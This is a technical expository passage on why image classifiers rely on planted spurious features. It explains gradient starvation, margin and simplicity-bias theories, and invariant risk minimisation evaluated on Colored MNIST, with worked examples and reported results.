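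Reliance on the planted feature also depends on the type of network, but the ranking differs between studies. *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* (2025) compared three kinds of network on four small image datasets with planted features. Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how to combine them, relied on the planted feature most and convolutional networks least. Park and colleagues found the reverse on digits with class-specific textures. After training on digits whose texture always matched their class, a small attention-based network correctly classified 48.0% of digits with conflicting textures, compared with 3.2% for a small convolutional network.

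Early training with an unreliable texture did not prevent later reliance on texture either. Park and colleagues continued to train the two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 photographs in which texture strongly predicted the class. After one epoch, even the networks that had started with an uninformative texture followed texture on 82.7% of conflicting images, up from 6.8%. After 48 epochs, all the networks followed it on every conflicting image.

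## Mathematical explanations of why a planted feature displaces the object

A network can minimise cross-entropy using either the texture or the digit, so its reliance on the texture rather than the digit must come from how gradient descent reaches a solution. A classifier with only two weights shows much of how this happens.

### A planted feature three times as large

Let the label *y* be +1 or −1, and let each training image consist of two numbers, a planted feature equal to 3*y* and a core feature equal to *y*. Both give the label perfectly. Logistic regression computes a score *s* = *w*ₚ*x*ₚ + *w*꜀*x*꜀ and answers with its sign. The product *ys*, called the margin, is positive when the answer is right, and the loss on an image is log(1 + exp(−*ys*)). One step of gradient descent with learning rate *η* changes the weights (*w*ₚ, *w*꜀) by

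*η* · 1/(1 + exp(*ys*)) · (3, 1).

The fraction shrinks as the margin grows, but it multiplies both weights alike. Weights that start at zero therefore keep the ratio 3:1 throughout training. When they reach (3, 1), the four tests give these margins:

| Test | From the planted feature | From the core feature | Margin | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | +9 | +1 | +10 | right |
| Swapped | −9 | +1 | −8 | wrong |
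| Removed | 0 | +1 | +1 | right |
| Randomised | +9 or −9 | +1 | +10 or −8 | wrong half the time |

A feature three times as large as another in the data gets three times the weight, and that weight multiplies an input three times as large, so the feature contributes nine times as much to the score.

As in the network that weighted the texture 5 and the digit 3, the planted feature determines the answer whenever the two features conflict, but the classifier still answers correctly from the core feature alone. Its confidence falls from 99.995% on aligned images to 73% on images without the planted feature. A planted feature that outweighs the object is therefore not enough to cause errors on the test with that feature removed. Errors also require either that the object contributes so little that other variation in the image outweighs it, or that the missing feature itself disrupts the network.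 The 3:1 example thus cannot explain the ResNet's large error in the pixel version of shiftMNIST.

### Gradient starvation

The fraction in the update is the probability the classifier assigns to the wrong class. It falls from 0.5 at the start of training to about 0.00005 at a margin of 10, so confidently classified images almost stop contributing to learning, whichever feature produced the confidence. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) calls this effect gradient starvation and shows in a simplified model that frequent features slow the learning of rare ones.

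Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave the idea a formal definition. They assume two classes and a network so wide that its output is almost a linear function of its weights during training, which researchers call the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime. Let **Φ** be the matrix of derivatives of the network's output, with one row per training image and one column per weight, and let **Y** be the diagonal matrix of labels. The singular value decomposition **YΦ** = **USV**ᵀ splits these derivatives into perpendicular directions, which Pezeshki and colleagues call features. Feature *j* has a strength *s*ⱼ, and the network's response to it is *z*ⱼ, an entry of **z** = **U**ᵀ**Yŷ**, where **ŷ** holds the outputs. Feature *i* starves feature *j* if, at the end of training,

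d*z*ⱼ\* / d(*s*ᵢ²) < 0,

so that a stronger feature *i* leaves the network with a weaker response to feature *j*.

They prove that this happens for two features of unequal strength under cross-entropy with weight decay, provided the features are slightly coupled, meaning that the same images contain some of both. Without coupling, each image would train the network on only one feature, and confidence gained from the first would not reduce the gradient for the second.

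The two-weight classifier gives a rough sense of the size of the effect. If the planted feature is *B* times as large as the core feature, the core feature supplies 1/(*B*² + 1) of the margin. At a margin of 10, it supplies 5 when *B* = 1, 1 when *B* = 3 and about 0.1 when *B* = 10. The comparison with the theorem is loose, however, because a "feature" in the theorem is a direction in the network's derivatives and need not be anything visible. Every image in the 3:1 example lies on one line, so the decomposition finds a single feature that blends the planted and core features. Applying the theorem to a texture and a digit requires assuming that they correspond to different directions.

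Pezeshki and colleagues also show starvation in a small nonlinear network with 500 hidden units, trained on two interlocking, curved clouds of points. When no straight line separated the clouds, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the clouds were shifted slightly to leave a gap of 0.1 between them, the network used almost only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary passed very close to the points. Longer training, dropout, weight decay and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary. This example comes closer than the linear one to explaining failures on the removed test, because the network made almost no use of the second coordinate.

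Their remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces weight decay with a penalty (*λ*/2)‖**ŷ**‖² on the network's outputs. In their approximation, the network's fit to one image then no longer affects how it learns from another. The penalty would not help in the 3:1 example, because its gradient also points along (3, 1).

### Exceptions that should break the tie

In the 3:1 example, the planted feature always matches the label. Suppose instead that it takes the values ±*B* and matches the label with probability *p* < 1. A linear classifier trained for long enough on separable data approaches the max-margin solution, the shortest weight vector that gives every training image a margin of at least 1. Images with a matching planted feature require *w*꜀ + *Bw*ₚ ≥ 1, and the exceptions require *w*꜀ − *Bw*ₚ ≥ 1. The shortest solution is *w*꜀ = 1 and *w*ₚ = 0, so even very rare exceptions should lead the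 classifier to give the planted feature zero weight.

In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied why classifiers rely on a planted feature even in tasks designed to be easy. In these tasks, the core feature determines the label and has the same distribution in every domain. The planted feature takes two values in training, is independent of the core feature within each class, and has its own input coordinate. Each condition rules out a more obvious cause of failure, leaving two that they call geometric and statistical skews.

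The geometric skew comes from the variety of real objects. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Nagarajan and colleagues observed that a linear classifier needs a longer weight vector the more images it has to fit. They take this as an empirical fact and do not derive it. Let **w**_all be the shortest vector that fits every image by the core feature alone, and **w**_min the shortest one that fits only the exceptions. Because exceptions are few, **w**_min is much shorter. The cheapest way to fit everything is then to let the planted feature handle the majority and use a short vector for the rest. With *B* = 1 and *q* = ‖**w**_min‖/‖**w**_all‖, they prove that

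1 − 2√*q* ≤ *w*ₚ ≤ 1/*q* − 1.

If *q* is 0.01, the planted weight is at least 0.8. Reversing the planted feature then lowers the margin by at least 1.6, which turns a margin of 1 into −0.6 or lower. If *q* is close to 1, which happens when exceptions are as common as matches, the upper bound forces the weight towards zero.

The statistical skew comes from limited training time. It appears even with the four possible images above, where the max-margin solution ignores the planted feature. For *B* = 1 and the loss exp(−*ys*), Nagarajan and colleagues solve the dynamics exactly:

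*w*꜀ + *w*ₚ = ln(1 + 2*pt*)

*w*꜀ − *w*ₚ = ln(1 + 2(1 − *p*)*t*),

where *t* is training time. At *p* = 0.9, the ratio *w*ₚ/*w*꜀ is 0.46 at *t* = 10, 0.17 at *t* = 1,000 and still 0.08 at *t* = 1,000,000. The planted weight never actually shrinks. It rises towards about 1.1, and the core weight slowly outgrows it. This classifier would pass a swapped test at any time, since its core weight is always the larger one, but it would fail if the planted feature were much more intense in the test images than in training.

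They also drew lines through CIFAR-10 photographs in ten colour patterns, one per class. The pattern matched the class in half the training images. A ResNet lost at least 10 points of accuracy when the relation between pattern and class changed. Both skews were present in this test, so they designed a second experiment to isolate the statistical one. They made two copies of each image, one with a matching planted feature and one with a conflicting feature, then duplicated the matching copies until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Repeating an image adds no new point to fit, so the max-margin solution stays the same. Networks trained on the duplicated data were still more vulnerable to changes in the planted feature, on both MNIST digits and CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 version had only about 5,000 distinct photographs and low overall accuracy, but its control set had the same limitation.

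Nagarajan and colleagues also made a classifier fail when the planted feature was uncorrelated with the class. They drew a line in one colour channel of every CIFAR-10 image and made it brighter at test time. A ResNet's accuracy fell by at least 27 points. In their explanation, the network uses the object's appearance in that channel, so anything added to the channel disturbs its predictions. A drop in accuracy after a change to a planted feature therefore does not prove that the network used the feature to predict the class, and experimenters need a control in which the feature is present but uninformative.

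### Large margins and memorised exceptions

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, found that memorising exceptions is another easy way for a classifier to fit them. Their inputs contain a planted feature ±*B*, a core feature equal to the label *y*, and many coordinates of random noise. One experiment used 1,000 training examples with 300 coordinates and *B* = 10, and the planted feature matched the label in 90% of them. Logistic regression reached a training loss of about 10⁻⁹, but its accuracy was below 40% on data where the planted feature matched the label only 10% of the time, even though the core feature was still a perfect predictor. It correctly classified about 90% of new examples whose planted feature matched the label and about 30% of those whose planted feature did not.

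The max-margin solution minimizes the length of the weight vector at a fixed margin, which favors the planted feature. Using the core feature alone requires a weight of 1, so the squared length is 1. A classifier can instead give the planted feature a weight of 1/*B* and fit the *k* exceptions by their individual noise patterns. In *d* dimensions, random patterns are nearly perpendicular, so weights that fit one exception hardly affect other images. A rough calculation gives a squared length of 1/*B*² + 4*k*/*d*. With *B* = 10, 10 exceptions and 1,000 dimensions, that is 0.05, far smaller than 1. However, the noise patterns do not recur in new images, so the classification of new exceptions depends only on the planted feature and a small core weight.

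Puli and colleagues prove that *Bw*ₚ > *w*꜀ with high probability if the sample of *n* examples is large, fewer than a tenth of them are exceptions, *d* exceeds a constant times *k* log(3*n*), and *B* exceeds a constant times √(*d*/*k*). The result also covers some classifiers with fewer weights than training examples, so shortcut learning does not require excess capacity, which many researchers blame for it.

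Puli and colleagues propose losses that push every margin towards the same finite value instead of rewarding ever larger ones. In their linear task with fewer dimensions than examples, only the core feature can give all images exactly the same margin, because the planted feature raises the margin of most images and lowers that of the exceptions. One of these losses is spectral decoupling, which works here for a different reason from the one Pezeshki and colleagues gave. Puli and colleagues point out that spectral decoupling helps in their linear task even though the task violates an assumption of the starvation theory.

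The argument depends on training examples in which the planted feature conflicts with the core feature. The 3:1 example has none, and every margin is already the same, so equalising margins gives no reason to move weight to the core feature. The textures and pixels of shiftMNIST also never conflicted with the digit in training, so this theory offers no obvious remedy for them.

### Simplicity bias

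So far the two features have differed in size or reliability, and a linear classifier could use either. Shah and colleagues vary the shape of the boundary that each feature requires. They measure a feature's simplicity by the fewest linear pieces a classifier needs to get the best accuracy from that feature alone. A feature whose negative values all belong to one class and positive values to the other needs one piece. A "3-slab" feature, in which one class lies in the middle and the other on both sides, needs two.

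Their theorem concerns data with one linear feature, one 3-slab feature and *d* − 2 coordinates of noise, where either feature alone determines the label. They train a network with one hidden layer of *k* units on the hinge loss, which is zero for any example whose margin is large enough. After a small number of steps, each hidden unit's weight on the linear feature is close to 2/√*k* in size, while its weight on the slab feature is at most of order 1/(√(*dk*) log *d*). The slab weights have hardly moved from their random starting values, but the test error is already tiny. The network would therefore fail the removed test, because it has almost nothing to use without the linear feature.

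Puli and colleagues object that a bias early in training does not explain why the network fails to learn the other feature later. Under the hinge loss, it fails because images with a sufficient margin stop contributing to the gradient. Under cross-entropy, the gradient from these images never reaches zero, and the theorem does not apply.

Experiments suggest that the bias lasts through training. In Shah and colleagues' MNIST-CIFAR data, each image in one class has a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car, and each image in the other has a 1 above a truck. They trained four standard convolutional networks, including ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, on 50,000 such images, and all four reached 100% accuracy. Randomising the digits shuffled the logits across the classes, while randomising the photographs left them essentially unchanged. The photographs did contain enough information to separate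 the classes, since GoogLeNet, one of the four networks, reached 95.4% accuracy when trained without the digits. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) extended the test to ten classes by pairing each digit with one CIFAR-10 category. Accuracy on images with mismatched digits and photographs did not rise later in training.

The digit is the core feature in shiftMNIST but the shortcut here, so a feature's simplicity matters only relative to that of the feature it competes with. The networks relied on the digit even though handwriting varies from image to image.

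Shah and colleagues found the same preference for the simple feature even when it was less accurate. Their synthetic data contained a linear feature that could predict the label with at most 95% accuracy and several 7-slab features that predicted it perfectly. Fully connected networks scored about 95% on new data and fell to 50% when the linear feature was randomised, although the same networks reached 100% when trained without it. Neither ensembles nor adversarial training made networks use the complex features in the synthetic data.

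These results seem to conflict with the margin account, because the networks learned a boundary with a small margin even though one that used both features would lie further from the data. Pezeshki and colleagues resolve the conflict by noting that gradient descent can maximise the margin in the network's internal representation while the boundary in the space of images stays very close to the data.

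### What "unbiased" means in the kernel theorems

Hermann and colleagues, whose experiments varied availability separately from predictivity, also analysed two-layer networks in the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime, where a network's behaviour depends on a kernel, a function *k*(**x**, **x**′) that measures the similarity of two inputs. The network builds its prediction from patterns called the kernel's eigenfunctions. Hermann and colleagues assume that two features, with class means *μ*₁ and *μ*₂ and scales *a*₁ and *a*₂, vary little within a class. The vector (*a*₁*μ*₁, *a*₂*μ*₂) is written **Aμ**.

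In a linear network the kernel is the dot product, and its only eigenfunction with a nonzero eigenvalue is

*φ*(**x**) = ⟨**Aμ**, **x**⟩ / ‖**Aμ**‖².

For a network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, they approximate the kernel with a quadratic formula and find two eigenfunctions. One is the linear function above, and the other also depends on the length of **x** and the square of its angle to **Aμ**.

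They then rescale feature *i* by a factor *b*ᵢ, recompute the coefficients of the eigenfunctions and measure how well the new prediction aligns with the old one, after normalising both. The sensitivity *ζ*ᵢ is a derivative of this alignment with respect to *b*ᵢ. They call a network unbiased if |*ζ*₁| = |*ζ*₂| whatever the scales. Linear networks are unbiased for derivatives of every order. For ReLU networks, the first difference appears at the ninth derivative:

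|*ζ*₁| − |*ζ*₂| = 5670 (*a*₁*a*₂*μ*₁*μ*₂)⁸ (*a*₁²*μ*₁² − *a*₂²*μ*₂²) / ‖**Aμ**‖¹⁸.

When the class means are equal, the sign always favours the more available feature. A feature with three times the other's scale remains favoured until its class mean falls below a third of the other's. The formula gives the direction of the bias, but a ninth derivative is a weak guide to how large the bias is in a trained network.

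The result for linear networks is consistent with the 3:1 example. With scales 3 and 1 and both means equal to 1, the eigenfunction is (3*x*₁ + *x*₂)/10, which has the same weights that logistic regression learned. It gives +1 on aligned images and −0.8 on swapped ones. The sensitivity is zero because a linear network has a single eigenfunction, so rescaling a feature in the coefficient can only multiply the whole prediction by a constant, which normalisation removes. "Unbiased" therefore describes how the normalised prediction responds to rescaling, while the swapped test measures how much each feature contributes to the prediction.

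Hermann and colleagues measured a third quantity, reliance compared with an optimal classifier. Their classes overlapped, so a linear classifier had one best solution, which gives a feature with three times the scale a third of the weight. Training towards that solution cancels the effect of scale, which helps to explain why linear networks showed relatively little bias. The 3:1 example has no single best solution, because many combinations of weights classify every training image correctly.

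### Shortcut learning under other losses

The 3:1 example does not depend on the tendency of cross-entropy training to keep enlarging margins, which is the cause proposed in the margin account. With the squared error (*s* − *y*)², every gradient step still points along (3, 1), and training ends at weights of 0.3 and 0.1. The margin is then 1 on the aligned test, −0.8 on the swapped test and 0.1 on the removed test.

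Lim and colleagues make a more general argument for linear networks. They model the training data as a mixture of clusters with shares *π*ₖ, means **μ**ₖ and variances *σ*ₖ². A shortcut arises because most images belong to clusters in which the spurious feature matches the class. Under squared error, the remaining error along a direction with kernel eigenvalue *λ*ᵢ decays as exp(−*ηλ*ᵢ*t*). Directions associated with large clusters have large eigenvalues, so the network learns the shortcut first.

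The imbalance remains after training. If the cluster means are perpendicular, the final weight along cluster *k* has the size

*π*ₖ‖**μ**ₖ‖ / (*V* + *π*ₖ‖**μ**ₖ‖²),

where *V* is the average variance within clusters. For two clusters with means of length 1 and shares of 90% and 10%, the weights are 0.47 and 0.09 if *V* = 1, but 0.99 and 0.91 if *V* = 0.01. Variation within clusters is what allows the larger one to dominate. Lim and colleagues also prove that, as the penalty in spectral decoupling becomes very strong, the ratios between the weights approach those under squared error. Controlling margins can therefore leave the shortcut in place, and they conclude that the preference for large margins is not the only major cause.

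The two theories conflict less than this suggests, because they assume different core features. In Puli and colleagues' task, the core feature equals the label exactly. With fewer dimensions than examples, minimizing squared error would also select it, since it alone fits every label perfectly. In Lim and colleagues' clusters, the core feature is noisy and no linear function fits every label, so the best linear fit to the training distribution also uses the spurious feature. Part of the reliance on the spurious feature that they describe is therefore a sensible use of extra evidence during training, as with the ink marks around skin lesions.

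Two common training methods, label smoothing and Mixup, can increase a classifier's reliance on a planted feature. Label smoothing replaces a target of 100% for the correct class with, say, 95%. Mixup trains on weighted averages of two images and of their labels. Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *For Better or For Worse?*, prove that in linear classifiers both methods favour whichever feature varies least within a class. With a target of 95% in a two-class task, the best margin is ln 19 ≈ 2.9 for every image, and any deviation raises the loss. A planted pixel with a fixed value for each class gives the same margin in every image, but the margin from an object changes with its shape and position. As the variance of the planted feature goes to zero, so does the weight on all features that vary. Under ordinary cross-entropy with weight decay, at least half the squared weight goes to the variable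 features if they separate the classes by a wider margin.

Chidambaram and Ge tested this with logistic regression on pairs of CIFAR classes, such as aeroplanes and cars, after setting one colour value of the top-left pixel to +0.1 or −0.1 according to the class. On unmodified test images, error was high at every strength of label smoothing and Mixup, and much lower with any amount of weight decay. The pattern was the same for a two-layer network on MNIST digits with faint background colours, which they reassigned among the classes at test time. Error was also high at zero strength, which is ordinary training without weight decay, so the experiments show that label smoothing and Mixup did worse than weight decay, but not worse than no regularisation. Weight decay succeeded because it penalises large weights, and the planted signal was so weak that using it required one. Chidambaram and Ge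 note that weight decay works only when the backgrounds are faint.

Label smoothing also drives all margins towards one finite value, the outcome Puli and colleagues recommend. The predictions differ because the data differ. Equal margins favour the core feature if it is constant within each class and the planted feature has exceptions. They favour the planted feature if it never fails and the object varies. To predict whether such a loss will help, an experimenter should therefore first check how often the planted feature is wrong.

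### Tests on image networks

Nearly all the proofs concern linear classifiers, two-layer networks or infinitely wide networks. The table lists each proof with the closest test on networks that classify images.

| Explanation | What the proof covers | Closest test on images |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient starvation | Very wide networks, two weakly coupled features | Output penalty on ResNet-50, CelebA portraits |
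| Geometric skew | Max-margin linear classifiers | ResNet on CIFAR-10 with coloured lines |
| Statistical skew | Linear classifiers after finite training | Matching images duplicated ten to one |
| Large margins | Linear classifiers with noisy inputs | Margin-limiting losses on Waterbirds and CelebA |
| Simplicity bias | One hidden layer, hinge loss, early training | Digits above vehicles, four networks |
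| ReLU kernel bias | Two wide layers, little variation within classes | ResNet-18 on circles and squares of varying size |
| Top eigenfunctions | Linear networks, clustered data | Pretrained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and CelebA |
| Label smoothing and Mixup | Linear classifiers, two classes | Two-layer network on shaded MNIST |

The duplication experiment tests its explanation most directly because it changes the proposed cause while holding the geometry fixed. The digit-and-vehicle experiment confirms that networks can ignore a usable object, but it does not isolate the number of linear pieces required as the cause, because photographs and digits also differ in other ways.

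The starvation and margin theories lead to the same formula for the output penalty, so the penalty's success cannot show which theory is right. The size of the benefit is also uncertain. In CelebA, where gender is a spurious feature for hair colour, Pezeshki and colleagues report that the penalty raised accuracy on the worst-classified combination of gender and hair colour from 40.35% to 83.24%. Puli and colleagues obtained 72.8% from ordinary training after tuning the learning rate and weight decay, and 81.4% with the penalty. They suggest that a high learning rate and strong weight decay also keep margins from growing. The loss curves of their best ordinary model are consistent with this, as losses were similar for images that followed the spurious correlation and images that did not.

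The evidence for the eigenfunction account is Lim and colleagues' finding that shortcut labels are more available than the true labels. They identified the shortcut labels by hand from a ResNet-18's predictions on the test set. A stricter test would use the kernel to predict the shortcut before training.

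## Planted colour as a test of methods that seek invariant predictors

Ordinary training gives a classifier no reason to ignore a planted feature that predicts the label better than the object does. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM) as a method for finding invariant predictors. IRM also uses information about which environment each training image came from, so that the classifier can drop features whose relation to the label varies between environments. They tested IRM on Colored MNIST, where the planted feature is colour.

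### Why ordinary training should follow the colour

Arjovsky and colleagues make each image in three steps:

1. They give the image a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. They flip this label with probability 0.25. The result is the label that the classifier has to predict.
3. They colour the digit red if the final label is 1 and green if it is 0, but reverse the colour with probability *p*. This probability is 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment.

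The colour depends on the final label rather than the digit, so it usually matches the label even where the second step made the label wrong for the digit.

If the two training environments are equally large, the colour matches the label in 85% of the training images and the digit matches it in 75%. For a given label the two are independent, so an optimal classifier adds their log-odds:

colour: ln(0.85 / 0.15) ≈ 1.73

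digit: ln(0.75 / 0.25) ≈ 1.10

When the colour and the digit disagree, the colour is right 65% of the time, a log-odds advantage of about 0.6. The best rule on the training distribution therefore always follows the colour. This rule is right 85% of the time in training but 10% of the time at test, while a rule that always follows the digit is right 75% of the time in both.

Giving more weight to the harder environment would not change this. Even in the first environment alone, the log-odds for colour are ln 4 ≈ 1.39, more than the digit's 1.10. One family of robust training methods minimises the largest error across environments, and Arjovsky and colleagues prove that this amounts to minimising a weighted average of the environments' errors. Such methods would not help here, because no weighted average of these two environments favours the digit. Independence cross-entropy, the loss tested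 on shiftMNIST, would not help either, since it trains a network to use all the label information in the image, including the colour.

### The objective and its practical version

IRM divides the classifier into a representation Φ, which turns an image into features, and a final classifier *w*, which turns the features into a prediction. Let *R*ᵉ be the average loss in environment *e*. The objective has two levels:

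minimise Σₑ *R*ᵉ(*w* ∘ Φ) over Φ and *w*,

subject to: in every training environment *e*, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower loss than *w*.

If Φ keeps only the digit, the best *w* assigns the digit's class a probability of 75% in both environments, so the condition holds. If Φ keeps only the colour, the best probability is 80% in one environment and 90% in the other, so no single *w* is best in both. The same is true if Φ keeps both colour and digit. A Φ that discards everything also satisfies the condition, but its loss is higher than that of a Φ that keeps only the digit, so it does not minimise the objective.

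Solving this exactly would mean finding the best classifier in each environment for every representation considered. Arjovsky and colleagues replace the condition with a penalty, in a version they call IRMv1. The network's output Φ is now the logit itself, and *w* is a single number fixed at 1:

minimise Σₑ [ *R*ᵉ(Φ) + *λ* · (d*R*ᵉ(*w*Φ)/d*w* at *w* = 1)² ].

The derivative is zero if scaling all the logits slightly up or down would not reduce the loss in that environment. The constant *λ* sets the weight of the penalty, and at *λ* = 0 the method is ordinary training.

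A digit-only classifier with logits of ±1.10 has the right confidence in both environments, so its penalty is zero. A colour-only classifier with logits of ±1.73 is too confident where colour is right 80% of the time and not confident enough where it is right 90% of the time. Its derivatives in the two environments are +0.087 and −0.087, so its penalty, the sum of their squares, is 0.015. Its cross-entropy, summed over both environments, is about 0.28 lower than the digit-only classifier's. The penalty therefore makes the digit-only classifier score better only if *λ* is above about 19. This threshold is high because colour's accuracy differs by only ten percentage points between the environments, which keeps the colour-only classifier's penalty small.

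IRM could not identify the texture in the original shiftMNIST data as spurious. The texture matched the class in every training image, so its relation to the label would be the same however the experimenter divided the images into environments.

### What the reported accuracies mean

Arjovsky and colleagues trained small fully connected networks and averaged the results over ten runs. They trained and tested one of the networks on greyscale digits, which lack the planted colour.

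| Classifier | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the colour (calculated) | 85% | 10% |
| Always follows the digit (calculated) | 75% | 75% |
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

ERM's training accuracy is above 85%, the highest any rule can reach on new images from those environments, so the network must have memorised some of the noisy labels. Its test accuracy is above 10%, so it did not always follow the colour. If a network reads every digit correctly and follows the digit rather than the colour in a share *s* of the images where the two disagree, its test accuracy is 0.10 + 0.65*s*. This gives an *s* of about 0.11 for ERM and 0.88 for IRM. Misread digits also lower *s*, because with two classes, misreading a digit that disagrees with the colour gives the same answer as following the colour.

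A test accuracy of 17.1% is far below the 50% expected from guessing because the test is close to a swapped test, with the colour pointing to the wrong class nine times out of ten. On a randomised test, a classifier using only colour would score 50%. The formula for accuracy would become 0.50 + 0.25*s*, so ERM would score about 53% and IRM about 72%. The gap between them would be about 19 points, compared with 50 on the published test. IRM would be ahead on both tests, but the size of the gap depends mainly on how often the experimenter makes the colour misleading.

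The result also does not show that IRM's principle is needed to solve Colored MNIST. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that methods that match the distribution of the network's outputs within each class could in principle do equally well, because digits and labels are distributed identically in all three environments. Such methods would fail if, for example, one environment contained more 3s than another.

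### How many environments the method needs

Two environments were enough in the experiment, but the theory behind IRM requires many more. The theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues covers linear representations and requires more than *d* − *r* + *d*/*r* sufficiently different environments, where *d* is the number of inputs and *r* is the rank of the representation. Their Colored MNIST networks took 392 inputs (two colour channels of 14 × 14 pixels), so the theorem would require more than 783 environments for a representation that consists of a single number (*r* = 1). They call the requirement pessimistic and could not prove a corresponding result for nonlinear networks.

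*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) found a sharper threshold in a simpler model. Each image depends on invariant features, whose relation to the label is fixed, and on *d*ₑ environmental features, whose averages for each class change between environments. Both kinds follow normal distributions, and the training data are unlimited. For linear models, IRM finds the best invariant predictor if there are more than *d*ₑ environments. With *d*ₑ or fewer, it relies on environmental features, and some predictor that uses only those features has a lower training loss than the best invariant predictor.

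Colour in Colored MNIST counts as one environmental feature, and there are two training environments. A colour with two values does not fit the normal distributions, but the comparison suggests why the test is favourable to IRM. A photographic texture, a background or a camera's noise would vary in many ways, and two environments would seldom be enough to expose them all.

For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a predictor can almost minimise the penalised objective and behave almost exactly like the invariant predictor on the training data, yet revert to the ERM solution on nearly all images from a sufficiently different environment. If the environmental features reverse their relation to the label there, the predictor's accuracy is close to zero. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that this proof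 relies on environments that barely overlap, so that a network can treat each one separately. The proof therefore does not explain failures on Colored MNIST, where every combination of digit and colour occurs in every environment.

### A zero penalty for a classifier that uses colour

Kamath and colleagues found a failure that does apply to Colored MNIST. They reduced each image to two values, the class suggested by the digit and the class suggested by the colour, each coded as −1 or +1. With the original error rates, IRMv1 works as intended and finds the digit-only predictor. They then made the digit more reliable, so that it was wrong 10% of the time, while the colour was wrong in 20% of images in one training environment and 25% in the other. Under squared loss, ½(*ŷ* − *y*)², the methods give these solutions when the digit suggests +1:

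| Method | Output if colour agrees | Output if colour disagrees | Test loss, colour wrong 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 with a very large *λ* | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

IRMv1 relies on the colour more than ordinary training does, even though its penalty is exactly zero. The penalty measures only whether multiplying all outputs by one number would reduce the loss. When digit and colour disagree, the IRMv1 solution outputs 0.29, which is too low because the average label is 0.38 in the first environment and 0.50 in the second. When they agree, it outputs 0.96, which is slightly too high in both environments. These two errors cancel out in the derivative used to compute the penalty. Exact IRM would reject this predictor because the same output corresponds to different average labels in different environments.

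Adding more environments of the same kind does not help. The average that determines the derivative is a linear function of the colour's error rate, so a predictor that makes this average zero at two error rates makes it zero at every error rate. Kamath and colleagues show that IRMv1 keeps this solution no matter what training environments one adds, as long as the colour is wrong less than 28% of the time in each.

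All three predictors in the table also give the same answers, because the sign of the output always follows the digit. Each would be right 90% of the time on the reversed colours, so test accuracy would not reveal that two of them use the colour.

IRMv1 failed less severely in networks trained on images than in the two-value model. With the more reliable digits, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss, and IRMv1 did clearly worse only when the network processed the greyscale digit and the colour separately. The two-value model thus exaggerates the harm from IRMv1, but IRMv1 did lose its advantage over ordinary training.

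With a limited number of images, the digit's measured reliability differs slightly between environments, say 75.5% in one and 74.5% in another, so even the digit-only predictor violates the exact condition. Kamath and colleagues changed the error rates of three environments by half a percentage point or less and found that a strict version of the penalty left only the useless predictor that always outputs zero. So *λ* must be large enough to rule out colour without also ruling out the digit.

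Networks do sometimes collapse in this way. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) reports a loss of 0.69 for IRMv1 in both training and testing on two versions of Colored MNIST. That is ln 2, the cross-entropy of a classifier that gives both classes a probability of 50% for every image, so a constant loss across environments can mean that the network has learned nothing. A different way of optimising the same objective lowered the test loss on one version to 0.47, against 0.24 for an ideal classifier, but left it at 0.69 on the other.

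### Choosing settings without the test data

Kamath and colleagues also point out how the original experiment reached 66.9%. Arjovsky and colleagues picked their ERM settings arbitrarily, but for IRMv1 they tried random settings and kept the network with the highest minimum accuracy across the training and test environments. They therefore chose *λ* using test data, although the method is supposed to handle the shift without access to that data.

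Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had both helped develop IRM, measured how much this matters in their 2020 paper *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. They built a testbed, DomainBed, and used it to test nine methods with the same networks and the same number of randomly chosen settings. For each method, they compared three ways of choosing among the settings. The table shows accuracy on Colored MNIST with reversed colours.

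| Settings chosen by accuracy on | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Held-back images from the training environments | 10.0% | 10.1% |
| A training environment left out of training | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Images from the test environment | 30.0% | 65.2% |

The log-odds calculation explains the first row. On held-back training images, a network that follows the colour scores 85% and one that follows the digit scores 75%, so selecting by accuracy on these images reliably discards the network that IRM was designed to find. The second method also fails because it leaves out one of the two training environments, so IRM trains on only one. The best classifier in a single environment automatically meets IRM's condition, and here that classifier follows the colour. The environment used for checking also favours colour.

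Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not accept selection on test images as a valid benchmark, and they limited it to 20 checks per method. The third row is still informative, because ERM had the same access to the test data and reached only 30.0%. With the penalty, training can find a digit-based solution that ordinary training rarely produces, but there is still no way to recognise that solution from the training data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete.

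Kamath and colleagues tested selecting networks by the value of the IRMv1 objective, which, unlike accuracy, includes the penalty. They used the original dataset with *λ* = 10⁶. Over 100 random settings, IRMv1 usually had a much lower test loss than ERM, but the network with the best training objective did notably worse on the test environment than a predictor that always outputs zero.

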